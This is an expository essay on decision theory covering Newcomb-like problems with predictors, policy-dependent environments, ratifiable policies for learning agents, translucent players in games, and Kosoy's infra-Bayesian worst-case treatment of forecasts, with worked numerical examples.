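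Omega's accuracy also depends on the agent. If Omega announces its forecasts to a defiant agent, every forecast will be wrong, however good Omega's methods are. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, avoids this by stating Newcomb's problem so that participants may know the predictor's accuracy, and even something about its method, but not its prediction.

A forecast may also cover much less than source code does. If an agent has two actions in each of ten situations, a forecast of its action in one of them is compatible with 512 of its 1,024 policies, while its source code is compatible with only one. Many programs return Y, so an agent that imagines having source code that returns Y faces the question of which program it would have had. Imagining a forecast of Y avoids this question, provided the agent's payoff depends only on the forecast and the action.

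### When the agent can compute the forecast first

Omega may compute its forecast, and the agent may be able to run the same computation before it chooses. Decision theorists on LessWrong call this problem *Agent Simulates Predictor*.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega has too little computing time to run the agent's program to the end, but it can study the code and prove simple facts about it. The agent has Omega's program and enough time to run it in full, so it does and learns the forecast. The contents of box B now seem settled, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But if the agent reasons like this, Omega can prove in a few steps that the agent will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. Omega therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that takes only box B without calculating anything gets $1,000,000.

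Whether such a weak predictor can be accurate about such a powerful agent depends on the agent. If the program performs a huge calculation, ignores the result and takes one box, Omega needs to read only the last line. But Omega is always wrong about an agent that computes Omega's forecast and does the opposite. This agent halts because Omega halts, so we can't exclude it on the grounds that it would run forever.

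On AXRP, Kosoy claimed that if other agents predict us, we cannot predict them, because otherwise the paradox would return. The first two rows of the table suggest that this is too strong. Omega can still be right about an agent that computes its forecast, if that agent always takes one box. The paradox excludes only an Omega that is right about *every* agent able to compute its forecast and act on it.

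In Agent Simulates Predictor, Taylor's robot can still assign $1,000 to two-boxing and $1,000,000 to one-boxing if Omega's program takes the robot's code as input. The problem looks dangerous for the robot because it sets aside its observations but uses the logical facts it works out, including what Omega's program returns. However, the robot has only worked out the forecast for its own code, "A". To score a policy of taking both boxes, it supposes that it has program B, and the forecast for "B" is the result of another computation.

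The robot does worse if Omega never reads its code and relies on a fixed calculation about robots of its make. That calculation returns the same forecast whether the robot has A or B. Once the robot has worked out the result, it treats it as given and takes both boxes, just as it refuses to pay when Omega bases the mugging on a digit of pi.

### How much more Omega knows than the agent

In the cases so far, the agent has either worked out its action or not thought about it. An agent may also have a rough forecast of its action, and Omega may have a better one. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) worked out how the better choice depends on how much more accurate Omega's forecast is than the agent's.

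Hoang divides the agent into a *decision system*, which makes the choice, and an *epistemic system*, which uses probability theory to predict and assess that choice. Omega has the same prior beliefs as the epistemic system and all of its data, perhaps more. It assigns probability ω to the agent taking one box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

Let *p* be the epistemic system's own probability that the agent will take one box. It doesn't know ω, but it has expectations about it. Let σ² be the variance of ω in those expectations, which measures how far Omega's extra data is likely to move its forecast away from *p*. With *R* for the prize in the opaque box and *r* for the sure sum, the epistemic system considers one-boxing at least as good if and only if

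*r* / *R* ≤ σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The derivation takes five steps:

1. If the epistemic system learned ω, it would adopt it, because Omega has the same prior and at least as much data. So the average of ω is *p*.
2. Given ω, the box is full with probability ω and the agent one-boxes with probability ω, independently. Both happen with probability ω², which averages *p*² + σ².
3. Dividing by *p* gives the probability of a full box if the agent one-boxes: *p* + σ²/*p*.
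4. The box is full with overall probability *p*, so a full box together with two-boxing has probability *p* − *p*² − σ². Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the probability of a full box if the agent two-boxes: *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*).
5. The difference between these two probabilities is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). One-boxing is at least as good when this difference times *R* is no less than *r*.

Suppose the epistemic system considers both choices equally likely and thinks Omega's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Then σ² is 0.01, and the box is full with probability 0.52 if the agent one-boxes and 0.48 if it two-boxes. With the usual sums, this difference is worth $40,000, far more than the sure $1,000. A variation in Omega's probability of about 1.6 percentage points either side of 50% would be enough to outweigh the $1,000.

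The right-hand side of Hoang's condition is the share of the agent's uncertainty about its own choice that Omega's extra data removes. If Omega has no extra data, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better. If Omega is nearly always close to certain, this share is close to 1, and one-boxing is better unless the sure sum is almost as large as the prize. If the epistemic system has all of Omega's data and more, it can work out ω itself, much as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Hoang shows that it then prefers two-boxing if Omega fills the opaque box whenever ω is at least one half. The same holds if Omega tosses its biased coin and the epistemic system considers the toss independent of the choice.

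Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but they use conditional probability, so a causal decision theorist would not accept them as a guide to choice. They also require *p* to be strictly between 0 and 1, so a robot that is certain of its action cannot use them.

Suppose the robot allows for a small chance of a random hardware fault that neither it nor Omega can foresee. If both have read and run A, Omega knows no more than the robot does, so σ² is zero and Hoang's condition favours taking both boxes. Before the robot read its code, the same condition could have favoured taking one box. Policy-dependent source code favours taking one box in both cases, because the robot sets aside what it has read when it compares policies.

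Hoang also describes the reverse game, in which Omega defies the agent's forecast of its own action. There are *n* boxes, and Omega puts a prize in the first one that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing. The agent knows this rule and its own probabilities, so it can work out where the prize is. Yet it estimates that it will choose the wrong box with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is at least 90% with ten boxes.

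### When Omega runs the agent's program

Omega might make its forecast by running A on a copy of the agent's situation, in which case Taylor's phrase "Omega predicts my action is equal to A()" literally describes its method. Omega is right as long as its run matches the original. The agent cannot get the forecast in advance by running Omega, because Omega would then run the agent again.

But the simulated agent reads the same listing and sees the same boxes as the real one. An agent standing in front of the boxes may therefore be the simulation, and reading its code won't tell it which one it is. This changes the advice of causal decision theory, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box *causes* Omega to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real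 agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets, one-boxing is better whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

The same reasoning can make a causal agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs its simulation only when the coin lands heads, to find out whether the agent would have paid on tails. Then the request for $100 is heard exactly once, by the real agent on tails or by the simulated agent on heads. An agent that hears the request can't tell from it how the coin landed, so it can give each possibility a credence of one half. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the toss.

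The agent's credences become controversial when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues consider an Omega that tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Counting the simulation, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, where an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin and erases her memory in between.

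"Halfers" say that the agent should still give heads a probability of one half, which leaves a quarter for being the simulation. "Thirders" count the expected number of choices and give the simulation one third. With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box. But suppose it holds $400,000:

| | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|
| Before the coin toss | $750,000 − $650,000 = $100,000 |
| Halfer | ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000 |
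| Thirder | ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000 ≈ $66,667 |

The thirder takes one box, which is the better policy, while the halfer takes both. This fits a result that Cooper and colleagues build on. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that when all predictions come from exact copies, the best policy is always among those that a causal agent with thirder credences can accept.

An agent that follows functional decision theory makes the same choice in Newcomb's problem as a causal agent that may be a simulation, but for a different reason. It supposes that it controls both its act and the forecast, whereas the causal agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

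### Predictors that do not simulate

Nothing so far gives a causal agent a reason to take one box if Omega predicts without running A, for example by proving a fact about it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. If behavior is what matters, a prediction that always matches the agent's choice might count as another copy of the agent.

Neal instead distinguishes predictors by whether they simulate the person. He describes predictors that could exist today, which examine people and use statistical patterns in how they choose. These predictors could be accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box, but they don't simulate anyone, and Neal argues that the rational choice is to take both. He thinks near-perfect prediction of people would require simulating their thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how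 a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell whether it was the simulation or the real person, so causal decision theory would recommend taking one box.

On Neal's view, an agent needs to know both how Omega predicts and how accurately. If the agent is a short program, one Omega might run it and another might prove what it returns, and both would be right every time. An agent that compares policies by supposing it had other source code would treat the two Omegas alike, because either one would have found that other code.

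Simulation can also make it worthwhile to choose at random. Neal shows this for a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations to improve its forecast. In a simpler case, Omega runs three simulations, each with its own random numbers, and fills the opaque box if at least two of them take one box. The transparent box holds $500,000. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. An agent that does so 90% of the time still gets a full box with probability 0.972, because one simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. It also takes the extra $500,000 one time in ten, for an average of $1,022,000.

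In that example, a small change in the agent's probability of one-boxing changes the chance of a full box only slightly. Cooper and colleagues show that whenever the dependence is continuous in this way, a series of simulation models can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The method fails for some problems where the dependence has jumps. In some of these, no reasonable way of assigning credences about being a simulation always lets a causal agent follow the best policy.

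## Environments that respond to the whole policy

An Omega that runs the agent's program is one of many ways for a policy to affect what an agent observes. A general definition can leave out the mechanism and record only the dependence. Let π be the agent's policy, which may now include random choices, and let *h* be everything the agent has done and observed so far. An ordinary environment assigns the next observation *o* a probability

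μ(*o* | *h*),

while a *policy-dependent environment* assigns it a probability

ν(*o* | π, *h*).

This second probability can depend on what π prescribes after histories that never occur. Multiplying these probabilities step by step, together with the policy's own probabilities for its actions, gives the probability of a complete history. An environment is then a function from policies to probability distributions over histories, as *belief functions and decision theory* describes it. In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor similarly said that an agent's world model may map a policy to a distribution of expected observations. In her view, theories such as physics constrain this model but do not fully determine it.

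If ν gives the same probabilities for every policy, the environment is ordinary and linear interactive causality holds. The transparent form of Newcomb's problem is not ordinary. With a perfect Omega, the agent first sees a full box B if π takes only box B upon seeing it full, and an empty box B otherwise. In an ordinary environment, every policy would have the same chance of seeing a full box, because the agent has not yet acted.

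In the opaque form, if the agent cannot randomize and we record only its payoff, an ordinary environment that pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two gives the right result for both policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that an ordinary model also works for a predictor that forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, but not for one that can predict only the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Suppose Omega fills box B with the same probability that π gives to one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes then always finds the million, but an agent that tosses a fair coin finds an empty box half the times it one-boxes. Since the same action has different results under the two policies, no function of the action alone can describe the payoffs.

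### Before or after the observation

The value of a policy at the start is the average value of the complete histories it leads to, weighted by ν. In an ordinary environment, a policy that is best by this measure is also best at every point it has a chance of reaching, so the agent gets the same result whether it plans everything in advance or decides as it goes along. In a policy-dependent environment, the two methods can give different results, as they do in the transparent problem once the agent sees the full box and treats its contents as fixed.

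Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied how agents that repeatedly act and observe could handle this. In their model, a hidden state *s* carries information about the agent that the agent itself lacks, such as whether Omega has filled the box. The agent's model of the world, μ, gives probabilities for the hidden state, for each observation and for each of the agent's own actions:

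μ(*s*, *h*) = μ(*s*) · Π μ(*a*ᵢ | *s*, *h*ᵢ) · μ(*o*ᵢ | *s*, *h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ is the history before step *i*. Every action must have a positive probability in every hidden state, because otherwise the agent could not condition on it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent's policy is deterministic.

The agent scores an action by adding the payoff *u*(*o*) of the next observation to the value of continuing with π:

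V(*h*, *a*) = Σ P(*o*) · [*u*(*o*) + V(*h*, *a*, *o*)].

Three theories share this formula but use a different P(*o*):

- **Action-evidential:** P(*o*) = μ(*o* | *h*, *a*) = Σ μ(*s* | *h*, *a*) · μ(*o* | *s*, *h*, *a*). The agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state.
- **Policy-evidential:** P(*o*) = μ(*o* | *h*, π) = Σ μ(*s* | *h*, π) · μ(*o* | *s*, *h*, π). The agent conditions on acting as π prescribes from now until the end of its life.
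- **Causal:** P(*o*) = μ(*o* | *h*, do(*a*)) = Σ μ(*s* | *h*) · μ(*o* | *s*, *h*, *a*). Only past actions and observations count as evidence about the hidden state.

The sums run over the hidden states. Causal decision theory has no separate policy version, because supposing an intervention on a later action provides no evidence about the current hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on only the next action.

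In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box starts with a 50% chance of being full and the predictor is 99% accurate. The three theories give these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
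| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent assigns $990,000 to looking and then one-boxing, but it can't carry out this plan because, after looking, it knows what the box holds and prefers to take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still endorse at each later step, so both evidential agents refuse to look. An updateless agent could look and one-box anyway. An agent that conditions on its policy is therefore not updateless if it also conditions on what it has seen.

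### A kitten and a doctor

The two evidential theories choose differently in another example. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that causes an illness worth −10. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1, but it is such strong evidence of infection that neither evidential agent would do it.

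Seeing the doctor is worth −4. Everitt and colleagues calculate that staying away and leaving any kitten alone is worth about −4.3 to the action-evidential agent and about −3.5 to the policy-evidential agent, so only the action-evidential agent sees the doctor. They explain that the policy-evidential agent treats its policy of not petting any kitten it meets as favorable evidence.

The formula doesn't quite express this reasoning. It conditions on the agent's actual actions agreeing with the policy, and an infected agent that meets no kitten cannot break a rule about kittens. The same material conditional appeared in the happy dance problem. The figure of −3.5 depends on the model giving a sick agent that has met no kitten another yes-or-no choice, with equal probabilities and no consequences. The policy prescribes "no" there, so conditioning on it removes half of these cases and makes infection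 look less likely.

Without this idle choice, the probability of infection given the policy is 0.84/1.64, or about 51%. The policy is then worth −5.1, and both agents see the doctor. If the agent instead conditions on how its program would respond to a kitten, whether or not one appears, the probability of infection falls to 20% and staying away is worth −2. This matches Everitt and colleagues' explanation, but it requires a fact about what the agent would do after an observation it may never make.

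The causal theory also depends on where the modeller puts uncertainty. The modeller can move all of it out of the hidden state and treat it as chance in the environment without changing the probability of any action or observation. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent behaves like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues say that nobody has a general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

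### Ratifiable policies

Those agents start with a model of their world. Bell and colleagues asked what happens when an agent has to learn from rewards instead. They define a *Newcomblike decision process* as one in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. In their example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in self-driving cars on random days, and other drivers don't know which style a car is using. Careful driving may do well in the test. But once other drivers know that these cars always drive carefully, they may cut the cars off, so the careful policy does worse than careful driving did in the test.

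Newcomb's problem becomes a process with one state. Let *p* be the probability that the policy one-boxes. One-boxing pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. The expected rewards are:

- one-boxing: 10*p*
- two-boxing: 10*p* + 5
- the whole policy: *p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*) · (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

The policy's value is highest at *p* = 1, where the agent always one-boxes and gets 10. Yet at every fixed value of *p*, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing.

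A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because box B is then empty and two-boxing gives 5 while one-boxing gives 0. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because two-boxing would give 15 rather than 10. No mixture of the two is ratifiable either, since it sometimes takes the worse action. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. In this problem, that requirement rules out always one-boxing, the policy with the highest expected reward.

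In *Death in Damascus*, the best policy is ratifiable. An agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. He can predict the probability that the agent will choose each city, but not the outcome of a coin toss. If survival is worth 10 and the agent goes to Damascus with probability *d*, its expected reward is 20*d*(1 − *d*). This is 0 if the agent always chooses the same city and 5 if it tosses a fair coin. The fair coin toss is also the only ratifiable policy, because with any other probabilities one city would be safer.

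### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action from past rewards and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and its probability of taking an inferior action shrinks to zero. They prove that the policy must then be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. If another action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would leave the policy.

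A learner that keeps trying both actions in Newcomb's problem therefore cannot settle on one-boxing. While it mostly one-boxes, its occasional two-boxing pays 15, so it starts to two-box more often and box B empties. A learner that stops exploring only has to be right about the value of the actions it continues to take, and these must have equal value. Bell and colleagues call a policy *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have equal value. This is true of every policy without random choices, including always one-boxing, so a learner that stops exploring may settle on one-boxing because it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.

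If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach one. The common *ε-greedy* learner takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores, and ε shrinks over time. It never gives two actions equal probabilities, so it cannot settle on the coin toss in Death in Damascus. It may still spend about half its days in each city, but it gets almost no reward because Death can predict which city it currently favours.

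*Softmax* learners can mix more evenly. They give actions with higher estimates a higher probability, and this preference gets stronger as a "temperature" setting falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus whose best policy, also the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature at different speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps at each speed. The learners reliably found the policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In a three-action problem that Bell and colleagues built, these learners almost surely never settle, because they drift away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get near it.

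Bell and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Five softmax runs showed no sign of settling. Five ε-greedy runs, with ε fixed at 0.01, switched between actions in ever longer cycles. The researchers conjecture that neither type of agent can converge here, but they have no proof. Even if an agent did settle on the ratifiable policy, it would choose each action a third of the time and average −3, the worst result any policy gets in this game. Always choosing rock guarantees a draw and earns 0.

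These failures come from assigning values to actions. Other researchers have studied learners that assign values to policies instead, and Bell and colleagues report that these learners usually converge to the best policy they consider. This avoids the problem in principle, but the learner then has to compare policies, and there are far more policies than actions.

### Players who may notice a change of plan

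Game theorists normally treat players as *opaque*, meaning that if one player switches strategies, the others don't change theirs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In its example, each of two firms can sue the other or leave it alone. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a larger penalty *p*. Each firm must discuss its plans with its board, and those plans leak to the other firm with probability ε. Suppose each firm expects the other to sue only if the other learns of a planned lawsuit. Suing then gains *r* but costs *p*ε on average, so both firms can rationally hold back when *p*ε exceeds *r*.

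In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) worked out the condition for a player who is less sure of the other's cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. It also thinks that if it defected instead, the other would notice with probability α and defect in return.

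1. Cooperating costs *c* and brings the benefit with probability β, so it is worth β*b* − *c*.
2. If the player switches, the other cooperates only with probability (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth (1 − α)β*b*.
3. Cooperating is at least as good if β*b* − *c* ≥ (1 − α)β*b*, which simplifies to αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

The detection probability therefore has to be at least *c*/(β*b*). With a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and β = 0.8, this is 1/3.2, or about 31%, and both options are worth 2.2 at that point. If β is below *c*/*b*, here 25%, even certain detection isn't enough. If α is 0, the player is opaque and should defect, as in the standard analysis.

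The condition applies only to players who already intend to cooperate. A player who intends to defect, and doesn't expect switching to cooperation to change the other player's behaviour, has no reason to switch. The condition also depends only on what the player believes about detection. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where the other player cannot notice a switch. They argue that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably inappropriate.

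Halpern and Pass give a general rule for beliefs like these. A function maps each situation and each possible switch of strategy to the situation that would result, including any changes in what the other players do. A player is rational if its strategy does at least as well, given its current beliefs, as any alternative would do given its beliefs about the situation after the switch. If the function can be anything, common belief in rationality rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The same test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. Cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places translucency between independent choice and perfect prediction, where others always anticipate a player's decision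 correctly.

### Policies and the code behind them

None of these definitions mentions source code, and neither does Demski's definition of a decision problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if the payoff depends on the agent's decisions but not on the algorithm that produces them. The problem in which the inspector fines robots for exceptions in their code is not decision-determined.

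A problem can be decision-determined and still be unfair to one program. Suppose Omega always runs the same deterministic program, A, and penalizes any player who makes the choice that A makes. If A takes X, the payoff depends only on whether the player takes X, so even an ordinary environment can represent the problem. Any player can avoid the penalty by taking Y, except a robot running A, which will take X. Omega can construct such a problem for any deterministic program, so none gets the best available payoff in every decision-determined problem.

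Random choice removes A's disadvantage relative to other players. If A picks one of *n* actions at random, and Omega's run uses different random numbers, every player has a 1/*n* chance of being penalized, whatever it does.

The same construction works with Newcomb's boxes. Omega fills box B if a fixed updateless program, A, would one-box, whoever the actual player is. A robot running A recognizes its own code in Omega's simulation, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent in the same game takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega has still filled box B. A programmer who knows how Omega works would therefore rather build the causal agent.

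Suppose A reasons as that programmer does. It imagines having another program while Omega still runs A, concludes that its choice doesn't affect box B, and two-boxes. But A also two-boxed when Omega ran it, so box B is empty and the robot gets $1,000. No other player in this game can get more, yet if A had one-boxed, its robot would have received $1,000,000. Whether A has done well depends on whether we compare it with other players facing the same Omega or with a different version of A that Omega would have run instead.

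### Supposing a different decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the agent's decision theory as a variable in a causal model and asks what the average payoff would be if someone set this variable to a given theory for a whole population, perhaps through education. This resembles the question "What if I used a different decision function?", which Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected, except that a policy-maker asks it about other agents.

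In Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. The average payoff under theory *d* is

*x* · P(two-boxing under *d*) + *z* · (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under *d*)).

Causal agents two-box and, if the predictor is accurate enough, evidential agents one-box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the population switches from evidential to causal theory. Each agent then gains the *x* in the transparent box but loses an expected Δ*z* from the opaque box, so the population does better under causal theory when Δ is below *x*/*z*. With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.001.

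Δ can be small even if the predictor is very accurate. Suppose it relies only on people's age and sex, which happen to correlate closely with their choices. Teaching everyone causal decision theory doesn't change their age or sex, so the forecasts stay the same and every convert gains $1,000. An evidential agent one-boxes anyway, because it uses the correlation between choices and forecasts rather than Δ. If the predictor instead reads brain activity that reflects a person's way of deciding, Δ may be close to 1, and converting everyone to causal decision theory would cost them nearly a million dollars each.

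Sjölander also proves, more generally, that causal theory does at least as well as evidential theory if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their payoff only through their action. The smoking lesion meets the second condition, because teaching people another theory doesn't change who has the lesion. Newcomb's problem violates it whenever Δ is not zero. In some intermediate cases, the best theory chooses at random. This can happen when raising the probability of two-boxing hardly changes the forecast at first, but changes it more and more as the probability grows.

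The model does not specify whether the forecast depends on the theory, so the modeller must decide. Taylor's robot must make the same decision when it supposes that it had a different program.

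## Choosing against the worst forecast that could still be true

To compare policies in a problem with a predictor, an agent normally has to know what Omega would have forecast under each of them. Kosoy found a way to avoid this requirement. Her agent treats the forecast as unknown, plans for the one that would leave it worst off, and expects an enormous reward if its own action ever proves the forecast wrong. She first described the method as part of quasi-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel developed into what they now call *infra-Bayesianism*.

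### Beliefs that leave something open

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent may instead hold a hypothesis that is a whole set of probability distributions, without any view on which of them is more likely. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent scores each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it:

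V(π) = min E(U | μ, π), taken over all μ in the set.

The agent then picks the policy with the highest score, a rule called *maximin*. This is like facing an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses the distribution that is worst for the agent. Kosoy calls this opponent Murphy, after Murphy's law.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile person resets both probabilities before every round. The second machine guarantees an average of 0.4 and the first only 0.3, so the agent always plays the second. It does so even if the first machine has been paying better, because past payouts don't help predict the next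 round.

Kosoy explained her reasons for not just averaging over the set to Filan (2022), in *14*, an episode of AXRP. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but the bits on odd days follow no pattern it has thought of. A Bayesian agent still needs probabilities for the odd days, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the probabilities for odd days unspecified and still learn the pattern on even days.

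Omega poses the same difficulty. An agent that Omega simulates cannot also simulate Omega, so no hypothesis the agent can hold describes its world completely. When a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't just combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, the main reason given was this problem, called *realizability*. Updateless decision theory does not tell an agent how to learn what follows from each policy in a world too complicated for the agent to model.

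### Murphy's guess

Kosoy turns a problem with Omega into a game against Murphy as follows:

1. Wherever Omega would forecast what the agent does in some situation, Murphy makes a guess instead.
2. The agent cannot see the guess directly.
3. Whatever depended on Omega's forecast now depends on the guess.
4. If the situation comes about, the agent's action shows whether the guess was right.
5. If it was right, everything continues as in the original problem. If it was wrong, the agent receives an infinite reward, or at least a sufficiently large one. Kosoy calls this outcome "Nirvana".

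In her version of counterfactual mugging, the agent plays round after round. The prize is worth 1, the payment costs 0.1, and refuting Murphy's guess earns 2. As before, Omega asks for money on tails and hands out the prize on heads. The average rewards per round are:

| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
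| Agent refuses | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

(The 1.9 is the reward of 2 minus the payment.) Paying guarantees 0.45 a round and refusing guarantees 0, so the agent pays.

In both rows, Murphy does the most harm by guessing correctly. If he guessed "refuse" for an agent that pays, he would withhold the prize and the agent would lose 0.5 on average. But half the time the coin would land tails, the agent would pay, and the guess would be wrong. That would earn the agent 2, or 1 on average, so it would end up better off overall.

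For this to work, the reward must exceed *L*/*t*, where *L* is how much the agent loses on average from a wrong guess and *t* is its probability of reaching the situation that tests the guess. Here that is 0.5/0.5, or 1. If the test came up only once in a thousand rounds, the reward would have to exceed 500. An infinite reward makes this calculation unnecessary, but even an infinite reward has no effect when *t* is zero. A condition called pseudocausality is meant to exclude that case.

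Since Murphy's best guess always matches the policy, the agent behaves as if its action controlled the forecast. Functional decision theorists want the same behaviour, but they need to suppose that a fixed computation returns something other than what it actually returns. Kosoy's agent only has to consider a game in which every combination of guess and action is possible. She argued that nobody had properly defined what it means to assume that the predictor is right in every counterfactual, whereas her game is well defined.

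The method also works when a digit of pi replaces the coin. Taylor's robot refuses to pay in that version once it has worked out the digit. Kosoy imagines an agent with a core that chooses the policy and a separate computer on which it can run programs. To the core, a digit it cannot calculate is like a coin toss. The core therefore adopts the policy of paying, and the agent still pays if the computer later reports that the digit was even. Only the core's computing power determines how far back such an agent can in effect commit itself. Kosoy also expected agents of this type to handle Agent Simulates Predictor, by learning from experience whether predicting or being predictable brings more reward.

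### Is this still the same problem?

One commenter objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens when the forecast is wrong. An agent that takes one box after Omega predicted it would take both finds the box empty and gets nothing. The commenter suggested that if Kosoy changes this payoff to infinity, she is solving a different problem.

She replied first that the agent does well in the original. In a repeated Newcomb problem with the ordinary payoffs, it will learn to take one box and collect the million every time. The infinite reward never arrives, but the agent never finds this out as long as Omega never errs. Someone who judges the agent by its winnings would have to call its behaviour rational, whatever it believes about events that don't happen.

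Kosoy also replied that counterfactuals have no meaning independent of an observer. From the agent's point of view, it would reach Nirvana if it outwitted the predictor. From Omega's point of view, an agent that one-boxed after a forecast of two-boxing would get nothing and would discover that its beliefs were wrong. For an outsider, an error by a perfect predictor has probability zero, so the question of what would follow from one has no answer. This resembles Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism, except that Kosoy's agent learns its counterfactuals as part of its hypotheses instead of deriving them from what it can prove.

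The commenter said he could accept this, and suggested another way to see it. The payoffs stay as they were, but a man called Bob, perhaps the mad scientist who built Omega, will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong. An agent that prepares for the worst forecast then takes one box. Bob's offer is easier to accept than an infinite reward, though the agent still has to believe that Bob exists.

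He also asked why an agent should choose by the worst case. Kosoy justified the rule by what it guarantees. She thinks of a hypothesis as a property the environment might have, such as "the bits on even days alternate". If the environment has one of the properties the agent considers, the agent gets, in the long run, at least as much as the best policy could guarantee given that property alone. She thought a more philosophical defence might exist but did not have one.

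Such a guarantee can be expensive, as another experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows. They gave agents two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The researchers measured how much each agent lost, on average, compared with someone who knew the true world from the start:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median loss |
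|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 |

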